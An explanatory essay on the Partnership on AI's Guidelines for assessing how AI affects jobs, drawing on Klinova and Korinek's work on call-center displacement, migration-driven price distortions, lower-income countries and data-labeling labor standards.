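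Today the $1 million test would cover every frontier model, because each costs far more than that to train. It probably wouldn't cover many products that other companies build on these models. A company can cheaply adapt an existing model to answer its customers and still displace hundreds of agents. The returns test would cover some of these products. For example, a chatbot that costs $50,000 and returns $1 million would far exceed the threshold. But expected returns are a company's private estimate, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company should have disclosed anything.

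### Can anyone predict the effects?

In an August 2023 essay for Brookings, *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks*, Klinova and Korinek acknowledge that it is difficult to predict what a new technology will do to jobs, but write that this "should not serve as an excuse for never posing the question". They think even uncertain predictions can help identify the riskiest uses early. They also argue against leaving the decision to the market, because tax policy and barriers to migration already make it too profitable to cut labor costs.

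This is a good case for asking the question, but it doesn't show that the answers will be accurate. In 2021, for example, Klinova and Korinek reasoned that chatbots would displace call-center agents. In 2022 Bell reported that demand for call-center workers was still strong, with "no reliable endpoint in the near or medium term". The 2021 analysis didn't indicate when the displacement would start or how far it would go, both of which an agent would need to know when deciding whether to retrain.

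In their 2021 paper, Klinova and Korinek acknowledged that effects through trade and supply chains are especially uncertain, and that scientists doing basic research face even more uncertainty. They suggested giving less certain effects a different weight. Korinek has since modeled scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030 with Jones and colleagues, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by that year. Anthropic has also organized its economic policy framework around scenarios, according to Brookings. Scenarios make uncertainty about the whole economy explicit, but they don't settle whether a developer should release a particular product.

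### Who has used the Guidelines

The Guidelines appeared with 13 endorsements, 12 from members of the steering committee that had guided the work and one from United for Respect, whose co-founder sat on the committee. The endorsers included people at OpenAI, Intel and Mastercard, but none of the statements committed a company to carrying out assessments. Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payments company Venmo, didn't mention the Guidelines in his statement. He predicted that companies would find cutting staff the easiest way to profit from AI, and hoped that policymakers were looking at ways to redistribute the profits.

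The Partnership on AI (PAI) says the US Department of Labor used the Guidelines as a "north star" for its 2024 principles on AI and job quality. PAI names no company in its accounts of uptake that has published a Job Impact Assessment. Companies may have used the tool privately, but there is no public example to show whether it changes what they build. In October 2025, PAI was still asking on its website for help to "refine, test, and drive adoption".

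In July 2026, three years after releasing the Guidelines, the Partnership on AI (PAI) said in *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* that it would update them with ideas from a workshop that month. The workshop was part of a new initiative, Shaping Economic Futures in the AI Era, which Michael George leads. Korinek and economists from Anthropic and OpenAI are on the initiative's steering committee.

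The initiative plans for the whole economy instead of assessing one system at a time. At the workshop, 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organizations considered two scenarios for 2030, one with slow disruption and one in which jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* lists the proposals that drew more support. Some continue ideas from the Guidelines, such as giving workers a voice in how companies develop and deploy AI. Another would change government purchasing rules to require suppliers to do impact assessments.

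Other proposals go beyond the Guidelines, which deliberately left redistribution out. They include taxes on wealth from AI, broader unemployment insurance and public services that don't depend on having a job. In their 2023 essay, Klinova and Korinek had already suggested a very small basic income that would rise automatically if workers' share of income fell. Some workshop participants wanted similar automatic triggers for unemployment insurance, while others replied that governments have only built such measures after a crisis. Many doubted that the proposals would be enough if disruption came fast.

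## Workers in lower-income countries

According to Aspen Digital, Klinova's graduate research was about AI's effect on the growth prospects of low- and middle-income countries. In her later work, she argues that policies in rich countries can lead to job losses in poor ones. The world has plenty of people looking for work, but rich countries restrict immigration, which makes labor scarce and expensive there. Companies can therefore profit from inventing labor-saving machines. The machines then spread to countries that badly need formal jobs, and no tax system passes the gains on to the people who lose out.

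### Why rich countries invent labor-saving machines

Klinova takes the point about migration from the development economist Lant Pritchett. In *The Future of Jobs Is Facing One, Maybe Two, of the Biggest Price Distortions* (2019), Pritchett asks why some of the world's scarcest talent works on reducing the need for one of its most abundant resources, low- and medium-skilled labor. His examples include driverless trucks and Walmart's machines for cleaning floors and scanning shelves. Klinova also complained on How AI Happens that the best brains in AI were working "to economize on the world's most abundant resource, which is human labor".

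Pritchett argues that inventors respond to prices and that immigration law distorts the price of labor. He compares it to the American sugar quota. In 1987 a kilogram of sugar cost 18.5 cents delivered to the United States, but the quota kept the domestic price at 48.1 cents, equivalent to a 160% tariff. To measure the distortion in labor prices, Pritchett and two colleagues compared the wages of similar people working in the United States and in their home countries, such as two 35-year-old men who each had nine years of schooling in Guatemala. Pritchett discusses the possibility that migrants are more driven than people who stay, in which case the comparison could overstate the gain from moving. He concludes that barriers to migration have created the largest price distortion in history.

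Suppose a delivery driver in a rich country earns $20 an hour, an equally good driver abroad would move there for $10 an hour, and a driverless van costs $15 an hour. The van saves a company $5 an hour if the border is closed, but the company would have no reason to buy it if it could hire the driver from abroad.

The argument works best for jobs that someone has to do in person. A company can't use a driver in Manila to deliver parcels in Ohio, but it can use an agent there to answer its phones. Because it can already hire cheap foreign labor to answer phones, barriers to migration do little to explain why it would want a chatbot. They explain the demand for driverless trucks much better than the demand for language models, which mostly do work that people can also do remotely.

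Changing immigration law is also up to governments, and their results have varied. According to an essay from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Japan's agreements with the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam have brought in only a few thousand nurses and care workers since 2008. Candidates must pass licensing exams in Japanese, and only about 7% of the nurses have passed. Germany relaxed its rules on language and qualifications in 2023 and 2024, and issued around 200,000 work visas in the first year. The mismatch between where workers live and where they are needed will probably grow. Pritchett (2026), in *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, expects Africa to have 800 million more working-age people by 2050, while the most productive countries have fewer native-born workers.

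### Technology that suits the country

Economists call a technology appropriate for a country if it uses what the country has in abundance and needs little of what it lacks. Poorer countries usually have plenty of labor and little capital. The Partnership on AI's Guidelines therefore treat AI that saves labor and requires a lot of capital as generally inappropriate for them. Opportunity signal OS5 covers systems that suit lower-income places, for instance by creating good jobs for people without much schooling. Risk signal RS4 covers systems that move jobs away from places that would have few left.

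PAI argues that competition in export industries forces factory owners to adopt labor-saving machines even where labor is cheap, and it cites research on manufacturers in Tanzania and Ethiopia. Suppose automated factories abroad cut the price of a shirt from $5 to $4. An exporter whose shirts cost $4.50 to sew by hand must then automate, cut wages or lose the order. Under RS4, an assessor should therefore consider a system's effects on jobs outside the country that first adopts it, even though those effects are hard to predict.

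Farming provides some evidence that inventors build for rich countries. *Inappropriate Technology*, a study of global agriculture, found that crop research concentrates on the pests and diseases of high-income countries, which supports Klinova's argument. It also found that new plant varieties spread less readily to places with different pests. This weakens the argument a little, because technology that suits a country badly may not spread there at all. Software probably spreads more easily than seeds, but a chatbot that handles a local language badly would have a similar problem.

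### How a country can lose while the world gains

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how labor-saving technology could make a whole country poorer. Klinova commented on the paper, which Korinek wrote with Joseph Stiglitz, an economist at Columbia University.

In their simplest model, the world makes its goods from capital and labor. A poor country owns no capital and exports goods made by its workers. Output per worker is *k*^α, where *k* is the world's capital per worker and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Workers receive the rest, so the wage is (1 − α)*k*^α. Automation raises α, which increases total output if *k* is above 1 in the model's units but reduces labor's share. A small rise in α lowers the wage if *k* is below *e*^(1/(1−α)).

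For example, suppose automation raises capital's share from 40% to 45%. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper.

| Capital per worker (*k*) | Change in world output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +5.6% | −3.2% |
| 10 | +12.2% | +2.9% |

In the first row, the poor country loses 3.2% of its income while the world gets richer. Its exports now buy fewer imports, which economists call a deterioration in its terms of trade. A government could tax the winners to compensate the losers if both lived in its country, but here the winners live abroad, and no government has both the power and the motive to tax them.

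The loss may not last, because automation makes capital more profitable, which encourages investment, and with enough new capital wages recover. Korinek and Stiglitz find that, under standard assumptions, workers end up better off when capital and labor are the only inputs. But unskilled workers can still lose in the long run if skilled workers or the owners of land and natural resources capture the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz also accept that some AI may raise demand for labor, and that countries such as China, which no longer rely mainly on cheap labor, may gain.

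The model shows that such a loss is possible, but not that it is likely. Korinek and Stiglitz propose letting countries tax digital transactions within their borders, and suggest that a global minimum tax on capital might encourage inventions that use more labor. They also think poorer countries can adapt technology to their own needs, particularly in farming and services.

### Will the effects be slower and smaller?

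World Bank researchers expect AI to affect jobs in poorer countries less, and later. *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* describes a study of 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. The researchers estimated how much of each occupation's work AI could do and applied the results to labor surveys. Exposure was much lower in low-income countries than in rich ones, because more people there do manual work or deal with others in person. Many people there also lack electricity or internet access.

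The Center for Global Development's essay adds that automation is more expensive relative to labor in developing countries. A machine that costs $5 an hour saves money by replacing a worker who earns $20 an hour, but not one who earns $2. According to the essay, most of the job shortage in these countries would exist without AI. About 1.2 billion young people there will reach working age over the next decade, and the countries are on track to create only about 420 million jobs.

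These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon replace most workers in poor countries. They are less reassuring about exports, because a small group of exposed workers can earn a large share of a country's foreign income. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, a small part of the country's workforce, but brought in $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

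*AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how South Korea started with low wages and learned skills as it moved from textiles to heavy industry and then to electronics. Factories now need more capital and fewer workers, so some African governments have turned to digital services instead. Kenya wants to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years. The essay argues that AI may automate this work just as these countries are trying to enter the market. Low average exposure to AI would not help them much if the exposed jobs are the ones they are counting on for growth.

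AI can also supply expertise that poor countries lack. The World Bank researchers suggest using it to make medical and teaching expertise more accessible, and another essay from the Center for Global Development argues that an extra hour of a teacher's attention or a clinician's judgment is worth most in low- and middle-income countries. A tool that helps a village nurse diagnose illness lets the country's existing workers do more of what would otherwise require specialists it doesn't have, which fits PAI's definition of appropriate technology. This is the best answer to Klinova's pessimism about the spread of AI, though it depends on someone building tools for people who can pay very little.

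### What has happened to call centers

In their 2021 assessment of a customer service chatbot, Klinova and Korinek wrote that the displaced agents were mainly in the United States, India and the Philippines. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that the number of call-center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had been lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in no other quarter since 2009. However, the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, or roughly 3%, according to The Straits Times.

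Both can be true. The Philippine figure covers one country and one year, and includes IT and back-office work as well as call centers. Revelio Labs also found that the decline began in rich countries. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 agents worldwide worked in the Philippines, and their number grew by 3% to 206. For the total to fall by 5.3%, the number of agents elsewhere would only have to fall from 800 to 741.

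Neither figure shows how AI affected employment. The global decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but companies may also have cut staff for other reasons or moved customers to websites and apps. AI may have contributed to the growth in Philippine employment or slowed it. To find out, researchers would need to compare call centers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not.

AI could plausibly help offshore workers. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. The article cites research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. AI can also make customer service agents better at their jobs. According to the Center for Global Development's essay, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 agents,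 83% of them outside the United States. An AI assistant raised the rate at which they resolved problems by 14% on average, and by 34% for novices and less skilled agents.

Higher productivity protects jobs only if there is more work to do. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls is more or less fixed. If so, a company whose agents each handle 14% more calls needs about 12% fewer agents. According to the essay, a call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with an AI. It also notes that some companies dismissed their agents and soon had to rehire them.

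So far the evidence fits part of Klinova and Korinek's prediction. Call-center work is shrinking overall, but the losses started where wages are high, and lower pay may have protected Filipino workers for now. That protection won't last if AI can handle a whole call reliably for a few cents, because no human wage is that low. Displaced workers may also struggle to find equally good jobs. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of those who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. RS4 is meant to identify this sort of loss.

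### The people who label data

AI also creates jobs in lower-income countries. Developers need people to label images, review text and check the output of their systems, which PAI calls data enrichment work. Klinova founded PAI's program on the subject, Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line. The Guidelines list poor treatment of these workers as a risk signal, RS6. PAI mentions unpredictable pay, long and irregular hours, unfair rejection of finished work, and no way to challenge decisions about pay or ratings.

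PAI's main requirements are that buyers pay above the local living wage, write clear instructions and test them, and give workers simple ways to report problems and ask questions. On the podcast, Klinova explained that buyers often set a price per label without working out what a person can earn in a day. Suppose the living wage is $3 an hour and a buyer pays 5 cents a label. Someone who labels 80 images an hour appears to earn $4 an hour. But if an eight-hour day includes an unpaid hour for breaks and reading instructions, and the buyer rejects a fifth of the labels, the worker makes $22.40 for the day, or $2.80 an hour. Klinova pointed out that rejected labels can be the buyer's fault, because instructions that are too short lead to mistakes.

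The requirements are more specific than most of the Guidelines, and a buyer can check them without predicting effects on the wider economy. But they are voluntary, and a buyer who hires through a platform or contractor has to find out how much of the money reaches the workers. Klinova named the data-labeling company Sama as one of the program's first partners and called it a great one. Sama also produces the podcast, so her praise is not independent evidence of how it treats its workers.

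Data labeling also shows why OS5 needs to be considered together with RS6. The work employs many people and often requires little formal education, so it suits countries with abundant labor, but it can still be badly paid and insecure. Better conditions would not guarantee that the jobs last. In 2025, AI Frontiers listed data annotation among the services that AI may automate, while Kenya was investing in it.

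### AI that markets don't supply

Aspen Digital says Klinova is building infrastructure at the UN to speed up the development of beneficial AI that the market is failing to deliver. Pritchett describes a similar failure in medicine, where companies do little research on diseases that mainly affect poor countries because patients there can't pay much. He cites a proposal by the economist Michael Kremer for a fund that promises to buy a set quantity of a medicine if someone develops one that works.

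The same reasoning applies to DISHA, the UN program for relief agencies. People who have just lost their homes in a typhoon won't pay for damage maps, so companies have little commercial reason to make them. Unlike the Guidelines, this approach doesn't depend on companies giving up profitable products, but governments or donors have to pay for the work.
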